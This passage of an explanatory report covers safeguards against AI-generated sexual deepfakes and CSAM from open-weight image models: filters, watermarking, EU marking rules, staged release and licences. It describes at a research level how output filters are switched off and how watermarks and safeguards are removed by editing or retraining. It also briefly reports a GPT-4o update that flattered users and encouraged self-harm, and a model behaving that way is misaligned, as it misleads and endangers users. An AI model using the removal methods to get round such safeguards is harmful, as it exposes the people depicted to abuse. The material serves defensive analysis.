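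A service can avoid much of this by banning sexual images of everyone, because the filter then only has to recognise sexual content, and consent and age matter less. This is sensible for a general-purpose service, but it rules out lawful adult uses. It also leaves hard cases, such as suggestive pictures of clothed people, which may be harmless if the person is invented but humiliating if she is real.

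### Can software recognise a likeness?

In *Consent in the Age of AI* (DiResta, Klonick and colleagues, 2026), a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Elissa Redmiles, a Georgetown University computer scientist who studies these problems of consent and likeness, separates whether an image is fake from the question "Is this media of me?" Detecting fakes doesn't answer that question. Even after software has recognised someone, her consent still has to be checked.

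Face recognition is the obvious tool, but Redmiles says that hardly anyone has tested how well it identifies people in generated images, whose pixels follow different statistical patterns from those in photographs. It also gets harder with the number of people to search. If software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons, the chance of at least one false match among $N$ registered faces is

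$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N$$

The chance of a false match is 0.03 percent for a flight with 300 passengers but 63 percent for a register of a million people, so a filter checking against that register would wrongly match most invented faces to somebody. To protect the privacy of those million people, the operator would also have to collect and secure their face data.

Even a good match score may not show whether people would recognise the victim in an intimate image, which is what matters to her. Her family, her online followers and she herself may disagree about that. Redmiles and her colleagues show participants a picture, ask who it is, and compare the answers with the software's scores. They take into account whether participants know the person in real life and whether they share the person's gender and ethnicity. They also survey people about how they would feel about being shown in a sexual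 cartoon, which could be hurtful even if no one thought it was real.

Redmiles contrasts this with privacy research on training data. Researchers can define mathematically what it means to reproduce a photograph because they can compare the output with the original. But a likeness depends on who is looking, and she isn't convinced that anyone can define it mathematically.

Some likenesses are accidental. If a model was trained on many images of one celebrity, a general description can produce someone who looks very much like her. The prompt contains no name for a filter to catch, and the user may not notice the resemblance.

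Redmiles also argues that when companies ban all sexual content, they can drive people to parts of the internet where nobody has much control. She interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI for *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation* (2026), written with Jaron Mink and Lucy Qin. Three described making NCII, and several others had refused requests for it. The interviews can't show how common abuse is in these communities, since people who make NCII have good reason not to volunteer or not to admit it. But some of the creators distinguished between sexual content and abuse, which a nudity classifier can't do.

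### Who can switch the filter off

On a hosted service, the filter runs on the operator's computers, so the user can't remove it, but it helps only if the operator wants it to work. All 1,526 images in the Grok study had already got past whatever filters X was using. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services in which 70 percent complied with requests for nude images.

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home decides whether to use a filter. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation* lists Stable Diffusion's safety checker as a separate component from the network that makes the image, and the model works just as well without it. Abuse at home also goes unreported. Redmiles recalls that Stability AI filed no reports with NCMEC in a year when OpenAI filed far more. The gap probably reflects how much each company could see, and doesn't mean that people misused Stable Diffusion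 less.

Retraining a model doesn't disable an output filter, because the filter checks only the finished picture. This is an advantage over erasure, which further training can undo. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the company, which runs open models for its customers, keeps a checker on for SDXL (a later version of Stable Diffusion), FLUX, and all fine-tuned variants of both when they are used on its website. But it lets customers who connect their own software switch the checker off, partly because of false alarms. Anyone with the weights, including someone who retrains the model at home, can also leave the checker out.

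### Why ship a filter that people can remove?

Many of the people who download a model want the filter. CompVis warns that Stable Diffusion is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms", because its training data contained adult material. A small company that builds a greeting-card app on an open model needs a filter but may not have the staff to make a good one. The Center for American Progress complains in *CAP Report Calls for Greater Safeguards for Generative AI* that businesses building on other companies' models lack safety tools, and Redmiles finds that developers mostly put their filters on their own products. A filter released with the weights helps fill this gap, and the developer can use the licence to require businesses to keep it on.

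Shipped filters also catch accidents. If a hobbyist asks for a beach scene and the model generates nudity, the filter shows a black square instead, which is roughly what Stable Diffusion's checker was for. Filters can also stop casual misuse on websites that keep them switched on, and such misuse is common. According to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*, the non-profit AI Forensics put up an image-editing demo on Hugging Face without labelling it for adult use, and 73 percent of the 1,081 requests in a week were sexual. The article also reports that only 3 percent of the demos AI Forensics audited there checked their output.

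The case for shipping filters is therefore strong for businesses, reasonable for careless users, and weak for people who set out to make abusive images at home. Accuracy matters even when the filter is optional, because blocking a harmless request, such as one for a dolphin, gives the user a reason to switch it off. Renée DiResta, one of the podcast's hosts, points out that AI coding assistants can now explain to almost anyone how to set up an open model. In 2022, the difficulty of installing one probably stopped some people who might have misused it.

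## What can watermarks and provenance records do against harmful images?

Watermarks and provenance records attach information to an image about where it came from. A watermark is a hidden signal in the image that software can detect, and provenance metadata is a signed record attached to the image file. Unlike filters, they don't try to stop a harmful image from reaching people, but the information may still be readable months later, when the image turns up in a school group chat or a police investigation.

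Developers can mark the finished file, the finished picture, the noise the model starts from, or the model's weights. Their choice affects how well the mark survives copying and whether someone running an open-weight model at home can leave it out.

### Signed records

Most signed records follow C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. When a generator saves a picture, its software does the following:

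1. It writes a short record, for example that a particular AI system made the picture on a particular day.
2. It computes an exact hash of the picture.
3. It signs the record and the hash together, using a private key that only the operator holds.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file.

Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If someone has altered the picture or the record, the check fails. A valid record is therefore strong evidence, as long as the operator has kept its private key secret. Editing programs can add their own signed entries, which gives the file a history.

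A provenance record is easy to lose because it is separate from the pixels. A screenshot copies the picture without the record, and many websites drop metadata when they compress an upload. A picture with no record might therefore be a photograph or a reposted AI image. When a generator runs on a private computer, the computer's owner can also get the key it uses to sign records.

### Watermarks added to the finished picture

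Developers can train two networks together to put a watermark in a picture's pixels. An embedder encodes a message, written as a string of bits, by adding a pattern too faint to see. An extractor tries to read the message back. During training, software crops, blurs or compresses the picture between the two steps, so the networks learn patterns that survive these changes.

A watermark added after generation works with any generator, and a hosted service can apply it to every image it sends out. But the program that adds the watermark is separate from the model, like an output filter. The software that CompVis published with Stable Diffusion in 2022 added a watermark this way, and people who ran the model with other software could leave that step out.

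### Tree-Ring: a mark in the starting noise

Wen, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Tree-Ring Watermarks*, put the watermark into the random noise that a diffusion model turns into an image. They convert the noise into frequencies with a Fourier transform $F$, replace the values in a small region $R$ with a pattern $k$ of concentric rings, and convert the result back. The model then generates an image as usual, and the rings are not visible in it.

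To check a picture, the software runs the denoising process backwards and estimates the starting noise, $\hat z_1$. It then measures how far the frequencies in the region are from the ring pattern:

$$d=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\lvert k_i-F(\hat z_1)_i\rvert$$

A small distance means the picture probably carries the mark. The pattern consists of rings because rotating a picture also rotates its frequencies, and a rotated ring looks the same.

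Tree-Ring needs no extra training, but its detector needs the original model or a closely related one, and running the generation process backwards takes much longer than reading a hidden message. The mark comes from the program that generates the starting noise, not from the model's weights, so an ordinary program on a home computer produces images without it.

### Stable Signature: a mark in the decoder

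Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *The Stable Signature*, changed the model itself. They began by training an embedder and an extractor, then threw the embedder away. Next they fine-tuned the generator's decoder until the extractor could read the same signature $m$ in every picture. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$L=\ell\big(E(D_m(z)),\,m\big)+\lambda\,d\big(D_m(z),\,D(z)\big)$$

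Here $E$ is the extractor, $D$ the original decoder and $D_m$ the marked one. The first term penalises wrong bits. The second keeps each picture close to what the original decoder would have produced from the same latent $z$.

The decoder that generates the image also marks it, so there is no separate marking step for the user to skip. Edits of uploaded photographs also pass through the decoder, so a fake nude made from a school portrait would carry the signature. Of the four techniques, only this one still works when someone downloads a model and runs it unchanged with software they choose.

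### How many matching bits are enough?

Stable Signature uses 48 bits. Compression and cropping flip some of them, so the detector has to accept imperfect matches without accepting ordinary photographs. For an unmarked picture, each bit that the extractor reads is roughly a coin toss. If the detector requires at least 41 matching bits, the chance that an unmarked picture passes is

$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}=\frac{87{,}825{,}941}{281{,}474{,}976{,}710{,}656}\approx 3.1\times 10^{-7}$$

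That is about 3 in 10 million. A site that checked 100 million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag about 31 of them. With a threshold of 36 it would flag nearly 36,000, but it would also find more of the marked pictures that had been damaged:

| Chance that each bit is read correctly | Flagged at 41 of 48 | Flagged at 36 of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.9% |
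| 80% | 23% | 85% |
| 50% (unmarked picture) | 0.00003% | 0.04% |

Detection falls off quickly as edits corrupt more of the watermark's bits. When 80% of the bits survive, the stricter detector misses the watermark about three times out of four. The calculation also assumes that the bits are independent, but those from a real extractor may not be, so developers have to check the false-alarm rate on real photographs.

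A detector that looks for more signatures produces more false matches. Comparing one picture with the signatures of 1,000 models raises the chance of a false match to about 0.03 percent. That is still far lower than for face recognition against a large register, because the developer designs the signature to be easy to tell apart from chance.

### What survives editing and retraining?

Watermarks are fairly robust to the routine damage that happens to pictures online. Fernandez and colleagues cropped watermarked pictures to a tenth of their area and still identified more than 90 percent of them, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million.

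Watermarks are much less likely to survive editing with another AI model. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing*, tested eleven watermarking methods against AI editing, including changing part of a picture, changing all of it, and turning it into a video. Most of the marks were undetectable afterwards, though a new method the researchers built held up better. People who make sexual images often pass a picture through several tools, so they may remove the mark without trying to.

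Retraining a model doesn't affect the marking step for signed records, added watermarks or Tree-Ring, because none of them depends on what the weights have learned, but whoever retrains the model can leave that step out. An ordinary LoRA for a new face or style should leave Stable Signature's mark in place, because the mark is in the decoder and hobbyists' LoRAs mostly change the denoising network.

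A mark in the denoising network is more vulnerable to fine-tuning. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain in *SleeperMark* that models tend to forget such marks as they adapt to a new task. They designed a mark that survived fine-tuning, but it appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A developer can use the trigger to test whether a suspect model descends from its own, which could be useful against a nudifier. The images that the nudifier's customers make are still unmarked, because the customers don't type the trigger.

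These measures are weaker against deliberate removal. Hu and colleagues (2024) removed Stable Signature's watermark from a model with little loss of image quality, and Kassis and Hengartner (2025) cut the detection rate of the most resistant scheme they attacked to 43 percent. Kale and colleagues therefore want researchers to build open models that become much worse at making images if someone retrains them to remove the watermark. Like other forms of tamper resistance, this would face the unsolved problem of how much retraining it can withstand.

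### Does it help the victim if people know it's fake?

Marks are mainly a defence against deception. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) says the EU's rules for marking AI content are meant to help people recognise such content, "reducing the risk of deception and manipulation". This makes sense for a fake speech by a politician, because viewers who know the speech is fake have little reason to believe it.

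A fake nude can do harm even when everyone knows it is fake. In the Grok cases on X, users asked for the images in public and the chatbot posted them in reply, so anyone reading the conversation could see that AI had made them, and a label would have added almost nothing. A student whose classmates pass around a sexual picture of her is humiliated by the picture and by their sharing it, whether or not it has a small "AI" icon in the corner.

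Proof that an image is fake can still help a victim. Some viewers may believe the picture, and the victim may need to convince a parent or an employer that what it shows never happened. Such proof could also weaken some blackmail. Kale and colleagues cite a survey in which 13 percent of American victims of sexual extortion said the offender had used AI to make the material. In an Australian survey of young people, 41 percent of such victims said someone had digitally manipulated the material, which may include ordinary photo editing. A victim who can show that the picture is fake has a little less to fear from its release, but many people would still pay to keep even an obvious fake from their family.

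Watermarks and provenance records therefore don't remedy NCII. The remedies are to prevent the image or take it down. A site that leaves a fake nude online because it is correctly labeled has not addressed the victim's complaint.

### Tracing the source

A mark can also identify the model that made an image. Kale and colleagues describe this as feedback for developers, researchers and lawmakers. If many abusive images carry one model's mark, its developer learns that a safeguard is failing. Hotlines can usually tell only that an image looks AI-generated, so even a partial count by model would be an improvement.

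To find the person who made an image with a hosted service's watermark, police can ask the operator for the account records. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same decoder with the same signature, so the watermark identifies only the developer, who has no record of what people did with the model at home. A developer could give each business customer a decoder with its own signature, but if a customer leaks or publishes its copy, images made with that copy can be traced only to that customer.

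### Is there a real child to find?

For child-protection investigators, the most urgent use of watermarks and provenance records is to separate pictures of children who need rescue from pictures of children who don't exist. Analysts look for visible mistakes in generated images, but these are getting rarer as generators improve. According to Kale and colleagues, developers have adopted provenance tools partly to support this work.

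A watermark alone can't show whether an image depicts a real victim. Offenders also use generators to alter part of a genuine abuse image. Kale and colleagues warn that investigators may then be unable to tell whether it shows ongoing abuse, a survivor whom police have already found, or a fake. A watermark on the edited image would correctly show that AI had changed it, but an investigator who took it to mean that no child was involved could abandon a real victim. The researchers want provenance records that show which parts of an image AI has changed. Offenders might also copy an AI watermark onto an unaltered photograph to make it look synthetic.

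The absence of a mark is also weak evidence that an image is a real photograph. Suppose investigators seize 1,000 images, 600 of them photographs of real children and 400 synthetic. If a quarter of the synthetic images carry a readable mark, the detector picks out 100. Of the remaining 900, 600 are real, which raises the chance that an unmarked image shows a real child from 60 percent to 67 percent. If 95 percent of the synthetic images carried a mark, the chance would be 97 percent. The absence of a mark becomes strong evidence only when nearly all generators apply marks, including those that offenders run at home.

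### The EU's duty to mark

*Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38 percent. Marking had been voluntary, but Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now makes it compulsory.

It requires a provider, meaning whoever offers an AI system under its own name, to mark the system's output in a form that software can read and to make sure that people can detect the mark. A deployer, meaning whoever uses a system professionally, must put a visible label on deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deepfakes include realistic pictures of people who could plausibly exist, so the duty to label covers invented people as well as real ones.

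The law arrived in stages. Reed Smith (2026), a law firm, gives most of the dates:

| Date | What happened or will happen |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2026 | The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on how to comply |
| 8–9 July 2026 | The Commission and the EU's AI Board judged the Code adequate |
| 20 July 2026 | The Commission approved the content of its guidelines |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 began to apply |
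| 2 December 2026 | The marking duty reached generators that were on the market before August |
| 2 February 2027 | Companies that signed the Code must make their watermark detectors work together |

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) adds that they will apply only once they are formally adopted, after translators finish all the language versions.

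Fines for breaking Article 50 go up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower).

These duties apply to very few of the people who make fake nudes. Someone who uses AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes has no duty to label the result, and the Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes and post them on social media. A teenager who posts a fake nude of a classmate may be committing a crime but isn't breaking the labelling rule. Someone who regularly earns money from such pictures counts as a professional and must label them.

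A nudifier's operator counts as a provider, so it must mark every image if it offers the service in the EU, even if the company is based elsewhere. Operators already breaking other laws are unlikely to comply, and a separate EU ban covers systems that generate NCII anyway. Marking an image doesn't make it legal. The European Commission gives the example of suspected CSAM, where a site that receives a complaint must judge the image by criminal law and ignore the label.

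### What the rules ask of open-weight models

Article 50 applies to AI systems, which the Commission distinguishes from their components. The provider of a complete generator is covered even if it releases the generator under an open-source licence. But a developer that publishes only a model, without the software that makes it a usable system, has no duty to mark anything, though the Commission encourages it to build marking in. If a company then turns the model into an app under its own name, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duty.

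When somebody downloads bare weights and runs them privately, the rules therefore don't require the developer to mark the output or the user to label it.

The Code of Practice could have narrowed this gap. Its first draft, from December 2025, proposed that developers of open-weight models train marks into the weights, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. That would have favoured techniques like Stable Signature. When the second draft came out, the human rights group WITNESS (2026) asked for stronger requirements on open-weight models. But Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) describes the final version's rules on marking at the model level as "softened".

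In the final text, the independent experts who drafted it, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, generally require two marks on every image: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They don't name a standard for the metadata, but the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, considers C2PA the only technology that fits. Much less is compulsory for open models:

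- The Code "encourages" developers to build watermarking into the model but does not require it.
- Signatories must normally forbid users to strip the metadata. Under an open-source licence, a notice in the documentation about good practice is enough.
- Signatories must keep their signing keys secret, except where this isn't possible, for example when a system runs on the user's own computer.

The exception for keys is realistic, but it means a signed record from a home computer proves much less than one from a hosted service. The final Code's decision to let developers choose whether to add a watermark to the decoder is harder to defend. A strict rule would have been difficult to enforce, because no known watermark reliably survives retraining by someone determined to remove it, and the law requires only what is technically feasible. But many people download a model and never alter it, and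 a watermark in the decoder would cover most of their images with little downside.

Where the Code applies, marks must survive compression, cropping, screenshots, and even printing and scanning, as far as this is feasible. Companies must also test them against deliberate removal and copying. However, the Code sets no minimum detection rate, and companies may use their own tests until recognised benchmarks exist. That makes it hard for outsiders to tell a good watermark from a poor one.

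The rules on detectors may be more useful to investigators. Signatories must provide a free detector, with unlimited access for law enforcement, researchers and journalists. The IPTC points out that fact-checkers now have to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. The 2027 deadline is meant to end this. For suspected CSAM, a detector that runs on the investigator's own computer would be best, because uploading the image sends illegal material to a private company. The Code allows such detectors but also accepts ones that run only on the company's servers.

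### Who has signed?

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the Code's two sections, and 103 had signed the one for providers (European Commission, 2026). Those 103 include Black Forest Labs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google already has its own watermark, SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies Google works with on transparency.

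Stability AI, Alibaba and xAI (the company behind Grok) are not on the list. Hugging Face and Civitai are also missing, though sites that only distribute other people's content have no marking duty under Article 50. A company that hasn't signed may still mark its images, and must do so if the Act covers its systems. In that case, it must prove to regulators by other means that its marks are good enough. In *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), Gleiss Lutz expects regulators to use the Code as the practical standard even for companies that haven't signed.

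## What should a developer do before releasing the weights?

Before releasing the weights, a developer can filter the training data, suppress what the model learned despite the filtering, and build a watermark into the decoder. After the release, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two language models from OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to the hosted GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI can't do that for everyone using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month. Old image generators also stay in use. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) reports that in November 2024, Stable Diffusion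 1.5 was still offenders' most popular base model on dark-web sites devoted to child sexual abuse. Runway had already removed it from Hugging Face by then.

### From closed to open in stages

Release doesn't have to happen all at once. A developer can widen access step by step and stop if something goes wrong.

| Stage | What users get | What the developer can learn | Can the developer undo it? |
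|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Images in reply to requests | What people ask for, and what gets past the safeguards | Yes |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A retrained model on the developer's computers | What people teach the model, and how soon its safeguards fail | Yes |
| Partial weights | Some layers, while the developer runs the rest | How people use and change the part they hold | Mostly, by switching off its own part |
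| Gated download | All the weights, after giving contact details and accepting a licence | Who took the first copies | No |
| Full release | All the weights | What people publish or report | No |

Hosted access shows what real users try, which is useful because testers' prompts may not resemble those of offenders, as Kale and colleagues point out. Mistral AI, a French developer, told Portnoff and Simpson that it typically opens a new model to 5 percent of users and watches how it performs before gradually letting in the rest. But people planning abuse know that a host can keep logs and may wait for the weights, so a trial that turns up little abuse is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

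Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer offering hosted fine-tuning accept most training data, because people who expect the developer to block them will disguise what they are doing. But a developer of an image generator who finds CSAM among the uploads has to report it and can't let the training go ahead.

Releasing only part of the weights slows image generation. The user's computer runs some layers and the developer's server runs the others, so a diffusion model has to send data between them at every denoising step. If each exchange took a tenth of a second, an image made in 50 steps would take five seconds longer. Attackers can also try to reconstruct the missing layers. They have done this easily when the hidden part was small, and researchers don't yet know how much harder it is with large models. Encrypting the whole model is even further from being practical, because current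 methods work on models with tens of millions of parameters, and FLUX.2 [dev], the largest of Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 open models, has 32 billion.

To download that model from Hugging Face, people must log in, share contact information and accept the licence, according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [dev]* page. The page also showed more than 223,000 downloads in a month. The licence lets people pass copies on, and anyone who gets a copy from someone else skips these steps, so the company's list includes only the people who downloaded the model from Hugging Face.

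Casper and colleagues read the documentation for 16 popular open-weight model families, including six image or video generators that people use for deepfakes. They found no mention of staged release, though some developers may have staged their releases without saying so. A trial also helps only if somebody looks for the right problem. Stability AI ran a beta test of Stable Diffusion 1, but Kamachee and colleagues found no report of checks for fake intimate images.

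### Testing what people will do to the model

Before a hosted model's release, testers write prompts and look at the results, roughly as future users will. Users of an open-weight model can also retrain it, so testing with prompts alone covers only users who leave the weights unchanged.

For a fuller test, the developer gives outside testers a copy of the model and asks them to undo its safeguards using lawful material. The testers record how much data, time and money this takes, which gives an estimate of Creţu and colleagues' $t_1$. They should also retrain the model for harmless purposes and check the safeguards again, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. They should then run the same tests on the best models already available. If the new model is just as easy to misuse and makes better pictures, releasing it adds to the danger.

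Outside testers matter because developers tend to overrate their own defences. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing a defence often report that it survives thousands of examples of hostile training, while independent attackers usually defeat it within several hundred steps. Most of that evidence comes from language models, but it is a reason to be cautious about GIFT, which held for 2,500 steps in its inventors' own tests. Even several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. People can also merge a model with another or compress it, and researchers have hardly studied how well tamper-resistant safeguards survive that. Retraining tests can therefore expose weak safeguards without proving that those that pass are strong.

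Such tests are rare. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model with a published one, gpt-oss, which doesn't make images. Black Forest Labs' outside tests of FLUX.2 used only prompts, including about 2,800 in a final round on FLUX.2 [dev] before the company decided to release it. The company compared the model with its open rivals and did not publish a threshold that it had to meet. This comparison is a sensible way to judge how much danger a release adds, but it is less reassuring as a standard for the whole industry, because an unsafe model can pass if its rivals are also unsafe.

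### The test that developers may not run

The US ban on generating CSAM covers even an attempt made to test a safety system, as Meta told Portnoff and Simpson. Kale and colleagues set out who may do what:

| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold or view CSAM | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
| Use hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on it | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
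| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

The asterisks mark narrow exceptions. For example, a company that detects CSAM on its own platform may sometimes be allowed to turn the images into lists of numbers and train a detector on those. To access the images themselves, it would have to work with a hotline or the police. The table mainly reflects US law. Britain has moved to let authorised organisations test models under strict conditions, according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

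Because developers can't ask a model for CSAM, they mostly test it with harmless stand-ins, such as the blonde people in eyeglasses or the children in glasses from the experiments on filtering. They can also check separately whether the model can produce adult nudity and whether it can produce realistic, clothed children. If it can do both, the developer should assume that it can combine them. If it can't produce nudity even after retraining, that is a fairly good sign that it can't produce CSAM. Results in between are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how well a model's ability to produce a child in glasses predicts its ability to produce CSAM.

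It is easier to test whether a model can make fake nudes of adults, since a developer can use photographs of adults who have agreed to it. Developers therefore have little excuse for skipping this test.

Companies describe the legal limits differently. Google reports that it wrote more than 19,000 hostile prompts on child safety, covering text, images, video and audio, and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024, all "to the extent legally permissible". Black Forest Labs had its contractor's labelers mark outputs as potential CSAM, but doesn't discuss the legal position in its account. Kale and colleagues want researchers to develop audits that need no finished image, for example by stopping the denoising early or examining the weights. Nobody has yet shown that inspecting the weights can reveal whether a model can produce CSAM.

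### What can a licence do?

Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 [dev] and two mid-sized models under its *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which bans users from making CSAM or NCII or removing the model's protections. Users must either run content filters or check images for unlawful content before passing them on. The same rules apply to retrained versions. Anyone who breaks the rules automatically loses the licence and has to stop using the model.

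These terms have some force against a business. A company that builds an app on FLUX has a name, a website and customers, and Black Forest Labs says it may contact known deployers at random to check that they filter or review their images. Black Forest Labs can also sue, or ask a web host to take the service down. Businesses that want to make money from the model need a separate paid contract, and Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* repeat the duty to filter or review.

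The licence terms do almost nothing to stop an anonymous person at home. Black Forest Labs can't see what he makes, and someone willing to risk prison won't worry about losing a free licence. The woman in the picture can't enforce the ban either, because the licence gives no rights to third parties. Kamachee and colleagues call usage terms for open-weight models effectively unenforceable, which is true for private users but overstated for businesses.

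Black Forest Labs released the two smallest FLUX.2 models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict what people make. These models are the easiest to run at home, where a restrictive licence would have had little effect. But by choosing Apache 2.0, the company also gave up a way to restrict businesses that build on them. Restrictions have a drawback too, since many programmers won't call a model open source if its licence forbids particular uses. The European Open Source AI Index (2026) notes that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has not approved FLUX.2 [dev]'s licence.

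### Did companies keep their Safety by Design promises?

In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human got leading AI companies to sign a set of child-safety commitments called Safety by Design. They follow a model through its life:

- While developing a model, companies promise to keep CSAM out of the training data, deal with the risk of mixing children and adult sexual content, test the model as far as the law allows, and work on marking its output.
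- When they deploy it, they promise to assess it before hosting it, block abusive use, let users report problems, and publish what they did about child safety.
- Afterwards, they promise to keep their services from spreading harmful tools, pay for research, and fight CSAM on their platforms.

Eleven companies had signed by October 2025, when Portnoff and Simpson published the first annual report: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) reports that in the first year the companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content, removed hundreds of models built to make child abuse imagery, and filtered several training datasets.

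This is weak evidence that the companies kept their promises. They supplied the information themselves, and Thorn did not audit it. Thorn compared promises with actions only for companies that agreed to the comparison. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI only provided links to their own reports. Of the eleven companies, Stability AI is the best known for open image generators. Thorn also has an interest in the outcome because it organised the scheme and sells detection software and safety testing to AI companies, as its *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) advertises.

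Still, the gaps that companies admitted are probably real. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had not started regular testing for CSAM, although outsiders can't use its models directly. Mistral relied on Black Forest Labs for image generation but hadn't confirmed what Black Forest Labs did to prevent CSAM. Thorn concludes that hardly any open-source releases include provenance tools, and that companies need to give open-weight models the same care as their hosted ones.

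The larger gap is that Black Forest Labs, Alibaba and Tencent are not among the eleven signatories, although Black Forest Labs says it draws on Thorn's recommendations. Hugging Face has not signed either, although it helped write Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the paper behind the commitments. Thorn (2025) has since written a fuller protocol with AISI that covers hosting services as well as developers.

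### Ten open video models

Kamachee and colleagues looked at what developers do without such promises. They took the ten most downloaded families of open video models on Hugging Face in October 2025 and counted how often each appeared in sexual and in ordinary material. The table gives each family's percentage of the sexual material, then of the ordinary material.

| Model family | Search hits on Reddit | Model variants on Civitai and an archive | Videos on Civitai |
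|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x (Alibaba) | 40 / 16 | 62 / 41 | 94 / 91 |
| Stable Video Diffusion (Stability AI) | 46 / 24 | 8 / 9 | – |
| HunyuanVideo (Tencent) | 6 / 9 | 16 / 24 | 5 / 3 |
| LTX-Video (Lightricks) | 0.5 / 11 | 6 / 3 | 1 / 6 |
| The other six together | 8 / 41 | 9 / 24 | under 0.1 / under 0.1 |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together account for 86 percent of the sexual search hits on Reddit. The researchers describe all four named families as disproportionately sexual, but only Wan has a larger share of the sexual material than of the ordinary material on all three measures. HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video each have a larger share on only one. The counts cover all sexual content, so they are only a rough guide to abuse of real people.

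The researchers then searched the technical reports and licences for safeguards. They found mentions of filtering the training data for safety for four of the ten families, each less than a paragraph long. They found testing for sexual content mentioned for one family and a staged release described for none. Five licences mentioned NCII, including the one for Stable Video Diffusion. That model has the largest share of the sexual search hits on Reddit, so the clause evidently didn't deter many people.

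When the researchers wrote to all ten developers, only the makers of CogVideoX replied, briefly, to say that they had done some filtering and testing. The others may have done similar work without saying so, and the researchers read only English documents. More detailed reporting doesn't consistently go with less misuse. Cosmos, whose developers reported the most, appears in little sexual material, but so does SeedVR2, whose developers reported nothing, probably because SeedVR2 is a tool for restoring damaged video. Nobody can work out which safeguards made a difference without knowing what the developers did.

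### Does one careless release make everyone else's care pointless?

A developer who skips safeguards can argue that adding them would change nothing. Wan is already on thousands of computers, and anyone whose model refuses to make a sexual video can use Wan instead. On this view, a careful developer spends money on safeguards and risks damaging ordinary pictures without protecting anyone. Stable Diffusion 2 lends this argument some support, because people who disliked its filter went back to version 1.

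Whether the argument works depends on how good the careless model is. Suppose a person values model $i$ at $q_i - c_i$, where $q_i$ is how well it does what he wants and $c_i$ is the trouble of getting it to do so. An old careless model has $q=5$ and $c=1$, so it is worth 4 to him. A new model has $q=8$. Without safeguards it also has $c=1$ and is worth 7, so he switches. If safeguards raise $c$ to 5, it is worth 3, so he stays with the old one.

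In this example the safeguards haven't stopped him, but they have kept him from getting a better tool. If a rival releases an equally good model without safeguards, he gets his 7 anyway, and the careful developer's safeguards make no difference to what he can do. The objection is therefore correct when a model without safeguards is as good and as easy to find, but wrong when the careful developer's model is better.

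Developers' new models are often ahead of what offenders already have, because models age quickly. Stable Diffusion 1 couldn't make video when it came out. AI-generated abuse videos surged only in 2025, after good open video models had appeared, so those later releases mattered even though an unsafe image generator was already widely available. In March 2026 the IWF described offenders discussing new models and looking forward to the next versions, so they evidently don't think they already have everything they need.

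Kamachee and colleagues add that many people who make fake nudes are minors, who may give up at a small obstacle. This is plausible for minors who try to set up a model themselves, but less so for those who use a nudifier site, because its operator overcomes the obstacle once for thousands of customers. Making the model harder to misuse therefore helps against minors who set it up themselves, while nudifier sites are mostly a problem for hosts, app stores and the police.

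As evidence that friction works, the researchers cite Smith (2023), who concluded in a piece for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, that legal sales rise by 11 to 14 percent when search engines remove links to pirated copies. The copies were still available, but some people didn't make the extra effort to find them.

The comparison has several weaknesses:

- Search engines removed those links, so the result supports action by search engines and hosting sites more directly than action by developers.
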